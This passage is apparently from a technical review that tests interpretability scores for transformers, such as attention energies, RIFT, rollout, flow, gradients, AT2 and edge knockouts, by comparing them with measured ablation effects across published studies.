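Here $o$ is the head's output at the last position, after its output matrix, and the model uses the $u$ vectors to compute the two words' logits. In the theory, a candidate word's energy is the negative of its logit, so this is also an energy gap. It differs from a pair energy because it uses the value and output matrices as well as the queries and keys, and it gives one number per head instead of one per pair of tokens.

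Bhattacharjee and Lee then compared each head's predicted gaps with the actual gaps between the two words' logits in the full model. Head 5 in layer 3 (numbered from zero) had the strongest correlation, about -0.70 over the 20 prompts (p < 0.001). Because the correlation is negative, they call the head antagonistic and argue that it tends to work against the answer the full model scores higher. On the question about Germany, the head favoured "Rome" by 0.195.

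This correlation is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the p-value doesn't account for the head being the best of 144. If 144 independent scores had no relation to the model's gaps, at least one would still correlate this strongly with them about one time in ten. A negative correlation also doesn't show that a head usually opposes the correct answer, because a head that always helped, but helped less when the model was more confident, would have one too.

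The paper describes calculating the predicted gaps from the original token embeddings for every head. In the running model, however, a head in layer 3 reads vectors that three layers have already changed. If the calculation followed this description literally, the predictions would differ from what the head contributes.

For the ablation, Bhattacharjee and Lee chose a single prompt that GPT-2 gets wrong. After "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", the model's logit for "omnivores" was 0.85 higher than its logit for "herbivores". They zeroed the output of one head at a time.

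| Head removed | Correlation with the model's gaps | Gap for the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| None | | -0.85 |
| Layer 3, head 5 | about -0.70 | -0.88 |
| Layer 0, head 0 (control) | low | -1.72 |

Removing the head with the strongest correlation changed the gap by only 0.03. Removing a head that opposes the right answer should help, but this change was in the opposite direction. Removing the control head changed the gap by 0.87, about 29 times as much.

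Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that the antagonistic head matters across many contexts but can have little influence in a particular one if other heads outweigh it. They think the control head had a hidden function that this prompt revealed, and they see the model's decision as the result of many heads cooperating and competing. Their abstract nevertheless presents the ablations as confirming a causal link between the theory's predictions and the model's output. The reported numbers don't support this, because the head selected using the score had almost no effect on the tested prompt, while a head that wasn't selected had a large effect.

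One prompt is too little to show that the score fails in general. The control head's effect may be large because the head is in the first layer, so every later layer receives the altered signal. Replacing its output with zero may also do damage beyond removing information. A control from layer 3 would have been a fairer comparison. Ablating each of the 144 heads separately on all 20 prompts would take 2,880 forward passes of a small model and would show whether the predicted gaps rank heads by their effects.

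### Interaction energy through the layers

A theory of attention as energy minimisation would give a stronger reason to trust energy scores. If each layer moved the tokens to lower or raise some energy, the terms of that energy would describe how strongly each token pulls on every other. According to *YuriiFormer* (2026), Geshkovski and colleagues showed that self-attention can be understood this way, with tokens as interacting particles.

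Attention in a trained transformer may not exactly follow the gradient of an energy function. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives attention as a descent step on an energy function, but only when the keys share a matrix with the values and the queries share one with the output. An ordinary transformer learns all four matrices separately. In *YuriiFormer*, a standard attention layer follows the energy gradient only after two learned transformations have modified that gradient.

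*Part 1* of a series of posts on the forum LessWrong tests one prediction of the idealised theory. In that theory, the query, key and value matrices leave the token vectors unchanged, so each token moves towards the tokens that resemble it. The tokens form clusters, and the interaction energy in the table must rise at every layer. By this convention, the energy is highest when all the token vectors are identical. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours the most similar tokens.

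The author measured this energy in four sizes of GPT-2, in BERT, and in two versions of ALBERT, an encoder that uses the same weights in every layer. The prompts ranged from English prose to source code and mathematical notation, and $\beta$ took four values between 0.1 and 5. The author counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.1% of the energy. The energy rose overall from the first layer to the last, but it fell at at least one layer in every model, on every prompt and at every $\beta$. The results at large $\beta$ are provisional, because an earlier version of the test could count rounding errors as falls.

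A fall means that some tokens moved apart, which pure attraction can't cause. The author suspects that the value matrices are responsible, since a matrix with negative eigenvalues can push a token away from the tokens it attends to. The feed-forward networks, which the idealised theory leaves out, could also be responsible. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which only the feed-forward part learns. In this model, tokens cluster in the early layers and can leave their clusters near the last ones. The measurements in *Part 1* can't distinguish between these explanations.

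If the value matrices caused the failure, it has the same source as many errors of attention weights, because similarity determines which tokens interact but not what the interaction does. However, the test does not measure importance. It uses the similarity of token vectors rather than query-key logits, and the post explicitly makes no claim about the model's outputs. Even if the energy had risen without exception, that would not have shown that the pairs with the largest terms were the ones an answer depended on.

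### Energy scores in token merging

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Many patches are nearly alike, so a model can save computation by merging some of them. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformers with Spectrum-Preserving Token Merging*, choose which tokens to merge with an energy score, in a method called PiToMe:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j} f\big(\cos(k_i, k_j)\big)$$

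The score compares the key of token $i$ with the keys of the other tokens and doesn't use queries. The function $f$ keeps cosines above a threshold and replaces lower ones with a negative number. In a photograph of a bird, the patches of sky resemble one another, so they have high energies and PiToMe merges them. PiToMe protects tokens with low energies, on the assumption that isolated tokens carry more information.

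This score measures redundancy, which is somewhat related to ablation effects. Removing one of many similar patches should change little, because the rest supply the same information. But an unusual patch, such as a stray reflection in a corner, may be irrelevant to the question, and similar patches can matter a great deal together. Tran and colleagues reported that PiToMe saved 40% to 60% of the computation with small losses in performance. On one large image classifier, PiToMe reduced performance by 0.5% on average, compared with 2.6% for earlier merging methods.

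*Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (Yang, 2026) reported much larger losses under heavier compression. In the model ViT-Large, PiToMe and three other methods all lost between 23 and 40 percentage points of accuracy when they removed 11 tokens per layer instead of 9. All four use similarities between pairs of tokens. PiToMe did worst, and Yang attributes this to its energy score, which was accurate for identifying similar tokens but not important ones.

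To explain the collapse, Yang measured how stable the rankings were. For each of 1,000 images, he computed the similarity of every pair of tokens before and after adding noise to the image. In the model DeiT-3 Base, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of pairs was 0.88 in shallow layers but 0.27 in deep ones. The table compares this with two scores for individual tokens.

| Score | Shallow layers | Deep layers |
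|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pairs | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Distance from the average token | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.44 to 0.76 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

Yang argues that pairwise rankings are inherently less stable. With $N$ tokens there are about $N^2$ pairs, and disturbing one token changes its score with every other token, so the total disturbance grows with $N^2$, compared with $N$ for single-token scores. But that total is spread over about $N$ times as many scores, so the average disturbance per score need not be larger. The argument also doesn't fit the shallow layers, where the pairwise ranking was the most stable of the three.

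Another part of Yang's account explains the pattern better. Token vectors become more alike in deep layers, so their scores differ less and the same noise changes more ranks. Small true differences lower a noise ceiling in the same way. This similarity would affect any score that depends on small differences between tokens, which is consistent with the single-token scores also becoming less stable with depth.

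An unstable score may still be right, because noise in an image may change which patches the model uses. Even if the true effects stayed the same, two rankings with a correlation of 0.27 could each have a correlation of up to 0.80 with those effects. Stability doesn't show that a score is right, either, since a score that ranked patches by position would be perfectly stable.

Yang also built a method that judges importance using only single-token scores. It kept 81.0% accuracy on ViT-Large at a compression level where the four other methods fell to between 43% and 65%. But the method also divides tokens into those to protect, merge or delete, and in a test on another model this step accounted for most of the improvement. The gain is therefore only weak evidence against pairwise scores.

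### Indirect evidence on pairs

No published study appears to compare pair energies with the effects of cutting the same edges or of removing both tokens. Within one query and head, pair energies and attention weights rank edges in the same order, so the results of testing attention weights' rankings would also apply to pair energies. Removing both tokens is a different case, because an energy from one head may not reflect what other heads and later layers do with them.

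The nearest evidence on joint effects comes from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that say, for example, that the time from January to March is the same as the time from May to some other month, and the model had to supply "July". Its three most likely answers included the right one 85.4% of the time. They varied all three months and split the model's activation at the last token into a part for each month, a part for each pair and a part for all three together. For the first two months, $A$ and $B$, the pair's part is

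$$h_{AB} = \bar{\phi}_{AB} - \mu - h_A - h_B$$

where $\bar{\phi}_{AB}$ is the activation averaged over the third month, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the separate contributions of the two months. Like the measure of joint removal introduced earlier, it keeps only what the two tokens do together beyond their separate effects.

For each of the three pairs, the activation depended largely on the number of months between its two months. But when Arora and colleagues subtracted one pair's part at a time and let the model continue, the effects differed. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the part for the first two months around layers 15 to 17, but hardly changed when they removed the part for either of the other pairs. The part for all three months became important from about layer 18.

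They also computed each part's "energy fraction", its share of the activations' squared length after subtracting the overall average. This fraction followed the ablation results across layers. The share of the first two months peaked at layer 15, and the share of all three months rose steeply around layers 17 and 18. The presence of clear structure in a pair was a much poorer guide to the ablation results. Control experiments suggested that such structure can arise merely because two months occur in the same prompt, so a score that detected it would have marked all three pairs as important.

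## Rank correlation with single-token interventions

Researchers test a token score directly by removing or replacing each of several tokens in a prompt separately, then comparing the tokens' ranking by score with their ranking by effect on the model's output. Jin and colleagues did this with four decoder-only language models and 576 prompts, choosing the main comparisons before measuring the effects. They found that attention weights can predict these effects fairly well, but not if a score adds up all the routes from a token to the answer, as attention rollout and attention flow do.

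### Scoring a token by its best route

Their score, RIFT, uses the same network of links between positions as rollout and flow. As before, the strength $c$ of a link is half the average attention weight, plus one half for the residual connection if the link stays at the same position. RIFT treats each link as a wire with resistance $1/c$. A route from token $s$ to the position that produces the answer uses one link per layer, and its resistance is the sum over those links. The score is the inverse of the lowest total:

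$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_{\text{routes}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

A shortest-path algorithm finds the best routes for all tokens in one sweep from the last layer to the first. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the lowest resistance between position $j$ after layer $\ell$ and the answer position $t$ after the last layer. The algorithm starts with $B_L(t) = 0$ and an infinite value for every other position, then goes back one layer at a time:

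$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right]$$

Here $c_\ell(i,j)$ is the strength of the link from position $j$ to position $i$. After the final step, each token's score is $1/B_0(s)$. Computation grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens.

In the earlier example with tokens A and Z, the links from A to Z had strengths of 0.1 in the first layer and 0.3 in the second. Moving from A to Z in the first layer gives a resistance of $1/0.1 + 1/0.7 = 11.4$, and moving in the second gives $1/1 + 1/0.3 = 4.3$. RIFT uses only the route with lower resistance and gives A a score of 0.23. Rollout and flow also counted the other route in A's score.

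Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 per layer to a route's total. Moving adds 2 divided by the attention weight, which is 4 for a weight of 0.5 and 100 for a weight of 0.02. The route with the lowest total therefore tends to move only once. For the token that contained the answer, it moved only once in at least 94% of prompts. In the Qwen3 models, this move occurred at the same depth in 87% of the synthetic prompts, at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer position retrieves the value there, but they did not intervene on that layer to check.

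### Results on 576 prompts

Of the 576 prompts, 448 were synthetic. Most of these contained background prose and records such as "river: M", and asked for the letter paired with a word. Some required two steps, from a word to a second word, then to a letter. Others gave the same word two different letters and asked for the first. The remaining 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, like the one about the boat. The models were three versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion.

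Jin and colleagues scored 12 tokens in each prompt and replaced each token twice. For the synthetic prompts, they measured how much each replacement changed the gap between the logits of the correct letter and a letter that never appeared as a value. They averaged the sizes of the two changes.

The researchers had expected another score to work best: effective resistance, which lets current spread over all the routes at once. In an exploratory phase with 192 prompts for each of two models, its correlation with the measured effects was -0.14 and -0.01, while the best single route did far better. They then fixed the code, the sample sizes and a decision rule, and collected new prompts. The rule required RIFT to beat token distance (which ranks tokens closer to the answer higher), rollout and flow in each of nine sets of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. RIFT won all 27 comparisons.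 The table gives the range of average correlations over the nine sets. Some values were calculated from rounded differences and may be off by about 0.01.

| Score | How it uses the links | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | route with the lowest total resistance | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Widest path | route whose weakest link is strongest | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Multiplicative path | route with the largest product of strengths | 0.44 to 0.64 |
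| Largest attention weight | highest weight from the answer position in any layer | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| Rollout | sum over all routes | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Flow | maximum flow over all routes | -0.12 to 0.19 |
| Token distance | none | -0.19 to 0.12 |

Jin and colleagues added the widest path, the multiplicative path and the largest attention weight to the comparison after the main test, so these results are exploratory. The largest attention weight averages the attention from the answer position to a token over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest value. It beat rollout and flow in every set. RIFT scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the difference was statistically clear in eight of the nine sets. Most of RIFT's advantage over rollout therefore comes from not adding up all the routes, and a smaller part comes from how it chooses one.

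When Jin and colleagues included the lengths of the value vectors in the link strengths, the correlations stayed about the same on synthetic prompts and fell on Wikipedia questions, from 0.68 and 0.67 to 0.57 and 0.65. The algebra of one attention layer suggests that value vectors should also matter, but including their lengths may have added little because most value vectors within a head have similar lengths, as noted earlier.

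RIFT's correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 can be judged against the correlation between the effects of two single replacements of the same token, which was only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT correlated with the effect of a single replacement at 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between two replacements. These percentages overstate how close RIFT is to perfect, because the second replacement is also noisy. By the reasoning behind the noise ceiling, a perfect score would correlate with the effect of a single replacement at roughly the square root of the correlation between two replacements. For Llama on the Wikipedia questions, RIFT reached 0.61, the second replacement reached 0.63, and a perfect score would reach about 0.79.

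### How the choice of tokens affects the correlation

On the synthetic prompts, an indicator that marked only the words of the records relevant to the question predicted the effects better than RIFT did. Its correlation with the effects was 0.65 to 0.70, while RIFT's was at most 0.63. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT did better than a similar indicator that marked the answer and nearby words from the question, which reached 0.61 and 0.60. RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 in 115 of 128 prompts.

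A simple formula shows how much of a correlation can come from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Suppose a score correctly ranks a share $p$ of the tokens above all the others but orders the tokens within each group at random. Its average Spearman correlation is then approximately

$$\rho \approx 3p(1-p)$$

A record such as "river: M" has two words, so in the simplest prompts $p$ is 2/12 and the formula gives 0.42. (The indicator does better than this because it leaves the other tokens tied instead of ordering them randomly.) Among the less relevant tokens, RIFT correlated with the effects at 0.19 to 0.33. Multiplying these correlations by the remaining 0.58 and adding 0.42 gives 0.53 to 0.61, a range that includes the actual average for these prompts, 0.55. About three quarters of the correlation can therefore come from ranking two words above ten others.

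If all the words in a 200-token prompt were scored, the same perfect separation would add only 0.03 to the correlation. The correlation would depend almost entirely on how well RIFT orders the many tokens with small, noisy effects, so it would probably be much lower than 0.5. RIFT could still be just as useful for finding the two words that matter.

The test is narrow in other ways. The contexts were short, every answer was a single token, and no model had more than four billion parameters. The Wikipedia results include only the questions each model answered correctly, which was 72% for Qwen3 and 43% for Llama. RIFT also needs the full attention matrix of every layer, which the fast attention programs that many systems use don't return.

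### Why rollout and flow follow position

Because information in a decoder moves only forwards, a token far from the answer has many more possible routes to it than a token close by. With $L$ layers and a distance of $d$ positions, the number of routes is

$$N = \binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

For 28 layers, this gives 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back.

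Jin and colleagues prove that if every link has the same strength $c$, so that the network contains no information about content, all tokens get the same RIFT score but rollout scores grow rapidly with distance. The RIFT scores are equal because every route has a resistance of $L/c$. Rollout adds up the product $c^L$ over all $N$ routes, which gives a score of $c^L N$.

The proof shows that a token at distance $d$ gets a flow score of $c(d+1)$. The token has $d+1$ useful links in the first layer, one to each position from its own to the answer position. Each link can carry at most $c$, so the flow cannot exceed $c(d+1)$. The flow reaches this limit by using one route through each of these positions. Each route moves to its position in the first layer, stays there until the last layer and then moves to the answer position. The routes share no links, so each can carry $c$. A token 100 positions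 back therefore gets a score of $101c$ and the token just before the answer position gets $2c$, even though they differ only in position.

Real attention weights are far from equal, but flow has a similar limit there. All the flow from token $s$ must enter the answer position in the last layer, and it can come only from $s$ or later positions. The score is therefore at most

$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} c_L(t,j)$$

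In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, flow exactly equaled this sum. An earlier token adds more positive terms to the sum, so it gets a higher score regardless of the text. Across the three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. The order was less strict in Llama, where the correlation between flow and closeness to the answer ranged from -0.67 to -0.55. For rollout, this correlation ranged from -0.91 to -0.54 across the nine sets.

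The bias makes flow a poor predictor only because position had little to do with the true effects, as the results for token distance show. Two-step prompts were an exception because the relevant records came just before the question. On those prompts, the correlation with the effects was 0.50 for token distance and -0.50 for flow. In a test where the important words always came first, flow would look like an excellent predictor. A researcher can detect this by including token distance as a baseline and varying where the important words occur.

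Rollout's bias gets worse with more layers. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers, rollout favoured tokens close to the answer, with a correlation of 0.59. With all 28 layers, it favoured tokens far from the answer, with a correlation of -0.66. They tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow, without the position correction that Abnar and Zuidema recommended for decoders.

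Rollout did better in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), with a correlation of 0.49 in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and 0.47 in Llama-3.1-70B. Using 2,000 examples from three collections, the researchers replaced each chosen token's contribution to the final position with its value from a reference run and measured the drop in the log-probability of the next word. Jin and colleagues suggest that rollout did worse in their prompts because the relevant record could be anywhere. The choice of tokens may also have contributed. The *HETA* experiment, as described, patched the tokens that each method ranked highest, which would mean it tested the methods on different sets of tokens.

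The study's own score had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.75 with the patching results. Part of that score comes from masking each token and rerunning the model, so it is not a low-compute proxy. A ranking by causal tracing, which also uses interventions, reached only 0.62 and 0.59.

### Attention and gradients for image tokens

*Beyond Correlation* found a much lower correlation for attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The study randomly chose 32 image tokens in each of 200 examples, set one token's vector to zero at a time, and measured the absolute change in the log-probability of a fixed answer word. It also reported how many of the eight most influential tokens were in each score's top eight. A random ranking would average 25%.

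| Score | Spearman correlation | Share of top eight found |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.25 | 40.4% |
| Gradient at layer 9 | 0.59 | 67.5% |
| Gradient at layer 9, corrected | 0.67 | 73.9% |
| Exact ablation effect at layer 9 | 0.71 | 77.5% |
| Gradient of the final output | 0.76 | 81.8% |

Measurement noise cannot explain the result for attention, because setting the same vector to zero has the same effect each time it is measured. The study also proves that two networks with identical attention weights can respond differently to zeroing the same token, which agrees with the algebra of one attention layer.

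The gradient scores multiply each entry of a token's vector by the gradient for that entry and take the length of the resulting vector. Adding up the products instead gave a lower correlation, 0.43, although in theory the sum better approximates the effect of zeroing the token. Positive and negative products may have cancelled.

To save time, the main method reads a provisional answer from layer 9 and calculates the gradient only up to that point. The provisional answer matched the model's final one in 64% of examples. The corrected score had a correlation of 0.74 with the effects in these examples and 0.55 in the others. Measuring the final output mattered more than measuring the effect exactly, since an approximate gradient of the final output predicted the final effects better than exact ablation effects at layer 9 did.

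The correction divides the image tokens into eight groups by position and shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount, which depends on gradients for the question's words, so it can't change the order within a group. With gradients from a different question, the correlation was only 0.58, so the improvement depends on the question and not only on the token's position. For deletion, the correlation was 0.63 with the correction and 0.55 without it. These values are only slightly lower than those for masking, as expected from the agreement of 0.82 between the two interventions.

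These results seem to contradict those of Jin and colleagues, who found that gradients did much worse than RIFT on their synthetic prompts, with correlations of only 0.18 to 0.33. The studies' methods of removing tokens may explain part of the difference. A gradient multiplied by a token's vector estimates the effect of shrinking that vector to zero, which is how the image tokens were removed. Replacing one word with another instead moves the vector to a different place, and the direction of this move affects the outcome. The attention scores also differed, since the image study did not test the best route or the largest weight. The two studies therefore don't show that gradients are better for images and attention is better for text.

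### Learning which heads to use

Both RIFT and rollout average the attention weights over heads, although some heads are far more informative than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention to source $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, averaged over the response tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every prompt. Training starts with all the coefficients equal, so the score initially gives the same ranking as average attention.

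To create the training data, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 examples, giving every source a 50% chance of removal. They removed a source by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads, then recorded how likely the model was to produce the original response. They fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources predicted this probability as well as possible. The ablations take about 64,000 forward passes and are done once for each model. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

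The AT2 paper tested the scores on new random ablations of the sources, using responses that AT2 had not seen. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation, across ablations, between the actual probability of the response and the summed scores of the remaining sources. The paper also measured how much the log-probability of the response fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The tests covered news summaries and questions about documents, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also included a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for which the sources included the model's own reasoning before its answer.

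AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient score. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each response, a method that needs at least 32 forward passes to get similar results. AT2 did this even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Attention weights in these models therefore contained much of the information needed to predict ablation effects, but averaging over heads lost some of it.

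The linear datamodeling score cannot be compared directly with RIFT's correlations, because it ranks ablations instead of tokens. In the earlier example, one word out of 12 determines the answer, and a score that ranks this word first and the others at random has an average correlation of 0.23 over the tokens. About half of the random ablations keep the crucial word. If the score gives that word more weight than all the others together, it will correctly rank those ablations above the rest. By the formula $3p(1-p)$ with $p = 1/2$, the linear datamodeling score will then be about 0.75. This more fairly reflects how useful the score is for finding the crucial word, though it gives little information about the order of the other 11.

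The heads that receive large coefficients differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini they were mostly in the middle layers, and in the other two models they were spread more evenly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove less important passages from HotpotQA questions, which come with two relevant passages and many irrelevant ones. This improved the answers more than removing passages by average attention did.

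### Integrated Gradients in reasoning traces

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* compares Integrated Gradients with ablation in long reasoning texts, but its ablations remove changes to the model's activations rather than tokens. The prompts describe personal disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer is in the wrong. The researchers kept the model's response fixed and trained a small network to edit the residual stream in the middle layer so that the model, given one version of the prompt, would predict the words of the response as if it had been given the other.

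Each position received its own edit. Integrated Gradients divided the total improvement among these edits by combining gradients at 16 steps between no editing and full editing. The researchers then set one edit at a time to zero and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. They did this in each response for the five edits with the largest scores and five others chosen at random.

The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by length alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added some information, more clearly in Gemma. But half of the edits were chosen for their high scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. If the five highest-scoring edits were all positive and had larger effects than the five random ones, a random order within each group would give an average correlation of 0.76. The reported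 medians are compatible with a score that often separates large effects from typical ones but is poor at ordering effects of similar size. The lower correlation over all tokens in ten sample responses, mentioned earlier, fits this explanation.

### Whole components instead of tokens

Correlations can be much higher when the ranked units are whole parts of a model rather than tokens in one prompt. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) scored attention heads, feed-forward networks and the initial token embeddings by how strongly their outputs affect later layers. For a later attention head, the score measures how much the component's contribution to the attention logits varies across the available tokens, since shifting every logit equally doesn't change the attention weights. For a later feed-forward network, the score is the length of the component's contribution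 to the network's internal inputs. They summed these scores over all later heads or all later feed-forward networks, using 1,000 sentences.

For the ablation, Chen and colleagues subtracted a component's output from the input to either the later attention layers or the later feed-forward networks. They then measured the change in perplexity on 200 other sentences. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they calculated the Spearman correlation within each layer and averaged over layers. The average correlation was 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention ablations and 0.86 to 0.96 for the feed-forward ablations.

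Several features of the experiment favour high correlations. The score measures the signal that the ablation removes, and averaging over many sentences reduces noise. Chen and colleagues chose five components from each layer to cover the whole range of scores. Across the components of the largest model, the effects differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Noise can reorder effects of similar size, but it has little effect on the ranking if one effect is ten times as large as the next. By contrast, most of the 12 words in a prompt have small effects, and a single random replacement measures them poorly.

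A good ranking of components over many texts also doesn't show which ones matter for a particular answer. In a separate analysis, Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the answer through GPT-2 small on the name task described earlier, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. They compared these prompts with versions in which no name occurs twice, so the model can't solve the task in the usual way. In layers 2 to 6, the heads identified by earlier interventions were among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the altered versions. Components in the first layer received high credit in both versions.

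Chen and colleagues suggest that these early components act like a constant bias. If so, their high scores should agree better with zero ablation, which also removes constants, than with mean ablation.

### Routing weights between layers

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied Block Attention Residuals, a transformer that also uses softmax weights to combine information from different depths. Each layer receives a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the content, instead of the sum used in an ordinary transformer. The average weights may therefore seem to show which earlier layers matter.

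The model had 0.6 billion parameters and answered questions about lists of keys and values, with four possible answers. Javadov grouped the earlier sources into four families, set the weights of one family to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The table compares each family's average weight at the final token with the resulting fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. It has separate results for the inputs of attention layers and feed-forward networks.

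| Source | Weight, attention | Effect, attention | Weight, feed-forward | Effect, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | -0.193 |
| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either case. The mismatch is clearest in the feed-forward networks, where removing the embeddings did five times as much damage as removing the current block, although the embeddings had less than half the current block's weight. Nearly all of this damage came from the first third of the layers, which an average over all layers does not show. The previous block had 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight but no detectable effect.

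Javadov concludes that average weight and causal importance differ sharply. Average weight is a poor guide to the size of the effects and to which source ranks first, but a better guide to the ranking as a whole. The Spearman correlation between the four sources' weights and their signed effects is 0.8 for both attention layers and feed-forward networks. A random ordering of four sources would give a correlation at least this high one time in six, so the data are weak evidence for or against a general relationship.

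The masking formula for one attention head also applies here, because each layer's input is a weighted average and the ablation rescales the remaining weights. Removing the previous block may have had so little effect because its vector was close to the weighted average of the others, or because later layers did not use the difference. Measuring how far the vector was from that average would help distinguish these explanations.

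## Interventions on token pairs

Most of the experiments so far removed one token at a time, but an attention weight or a pair energy is a score for two tokens. To test it directly, a researcher has to cut the edge between the two tokens or remove both.

### Cutting an attention edge

An edge knockout sets the attention logit from position $i$ to position $j$ to minus infinity in a chosen head, and the softmax redistributes the lost weight among the other tokens. This changes the head's output at position $i$. The later layers run on the changed residual stream, and the researcher compares the model's final output with the original. *Back to the Question* (2026) notes that the parameters and all other attention connections stay the same. Position $i$ receives nothing from token $j$ through that head, but every other position can still attend to it.

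Geva and colleagues first used knockouts to study how models recall facts. According to *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), they found that a model builds factual predictions in stages, with essential information reaching the final position at specific layers.

Cutting the edge from token $j$ to token $i$ in one head usually removes only a small part of the connection between them. Other heads, in the same layer or in different ones, may still carry information from $j$ to $i$. Information can also move from $j$ to a third token in one layer and from there to $i$ in a later layer. If routes are counted by the layers in which information moves forwards, a 28-layer model with one token between $j$ and $i$ has 28 direct routes and 378 that stop at the token in between. Cutting every direct edge in every head would leave those 378 routes open, although the model may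 not use most of them.

If a knockout has little effect, the edge may have carried nothing useful, or other routes may have carried the same information. Researchers therefore often cut many edges at once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocked edges in two layers instead of one to stop information from leaking past the cut. Khan and colleagues cut edges in every head of at least four layers. Any cut this large disturbs the computation, so as controls they separately blocked other kinds of edges in the same layers, such as those from an option's scoring position to its description or to the other options.

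Cutting many edges at once gives less information about any one of them. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked all edges from one region of the prompt to the final position, over five layers at a time, and notes that the effect depends on the prompt and the choice of layers. An edge's score should therefore be defined for the same heads and layers as the cut whose effect it is meant to predict.

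### A knockout with controls

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used knockouts to study how models connect a cultural item with a group of people. One question asks who should speak about Feng Shui at a festival: (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American or (c) either. Each of their 847 questions had a second version in which someone from another unrelated group replaced the person associated with the item. For each version they computed

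$$S = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}$$

The binding strength is the size of the average difference in $S$ between the two versions. It measures how far the presence of the associated group moves the model from "either" towards choosing a person, regardless of which answer is right.

To find candidate heads, Floro and Benedetto measured the attention from the words for each person to the words for the item. They kept the two or three heads per model whose attention best distinguished the two versions of a question. In these heads, they cut the edges from the associated person to the item. As a control, they cut the edges from the unrelated person to the item instead. The table shows the changes in binding strength. The base models are the versions not yet trained to follow instructions.

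| Model | Associated person, instruction-tuned | Associated person, base | Unrelated person, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | -23.5% | -9.0% | +5.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | -13.2% | -13.8% | +5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -16.4% | -14.5% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | -12.3% | -17.4% | +5.3% |

Cutting the associated person's edges weakened the binding in all eight models, while cutting the unrelated person's edges slightly strengthened it in the instruction-tuned ones. Floro and Benedetto also cut the associated person's edges in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 random sets matched the effect of the selected heads, so a general disturbance of the attention can't explain the result.

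They also varied the strength of the edges gradually by changing the head's output to

$$o_{\text{cut}} + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{cut}})$$

where $o$ is the original output and $o_{\text{cut}}$ is the output after the knockout. A value of 0 for $\alpha$ gives the knockout, 1 the original model and 2 twice the edges' normal effect on the head. Binding strength rose steadily with $\alpha$ in four of the eight models and levelled off at high values in two. In both versions of Llama it dropped at $\alpha = 3$, so the effect of removing an edge does not always predict the effect of strengthening it.

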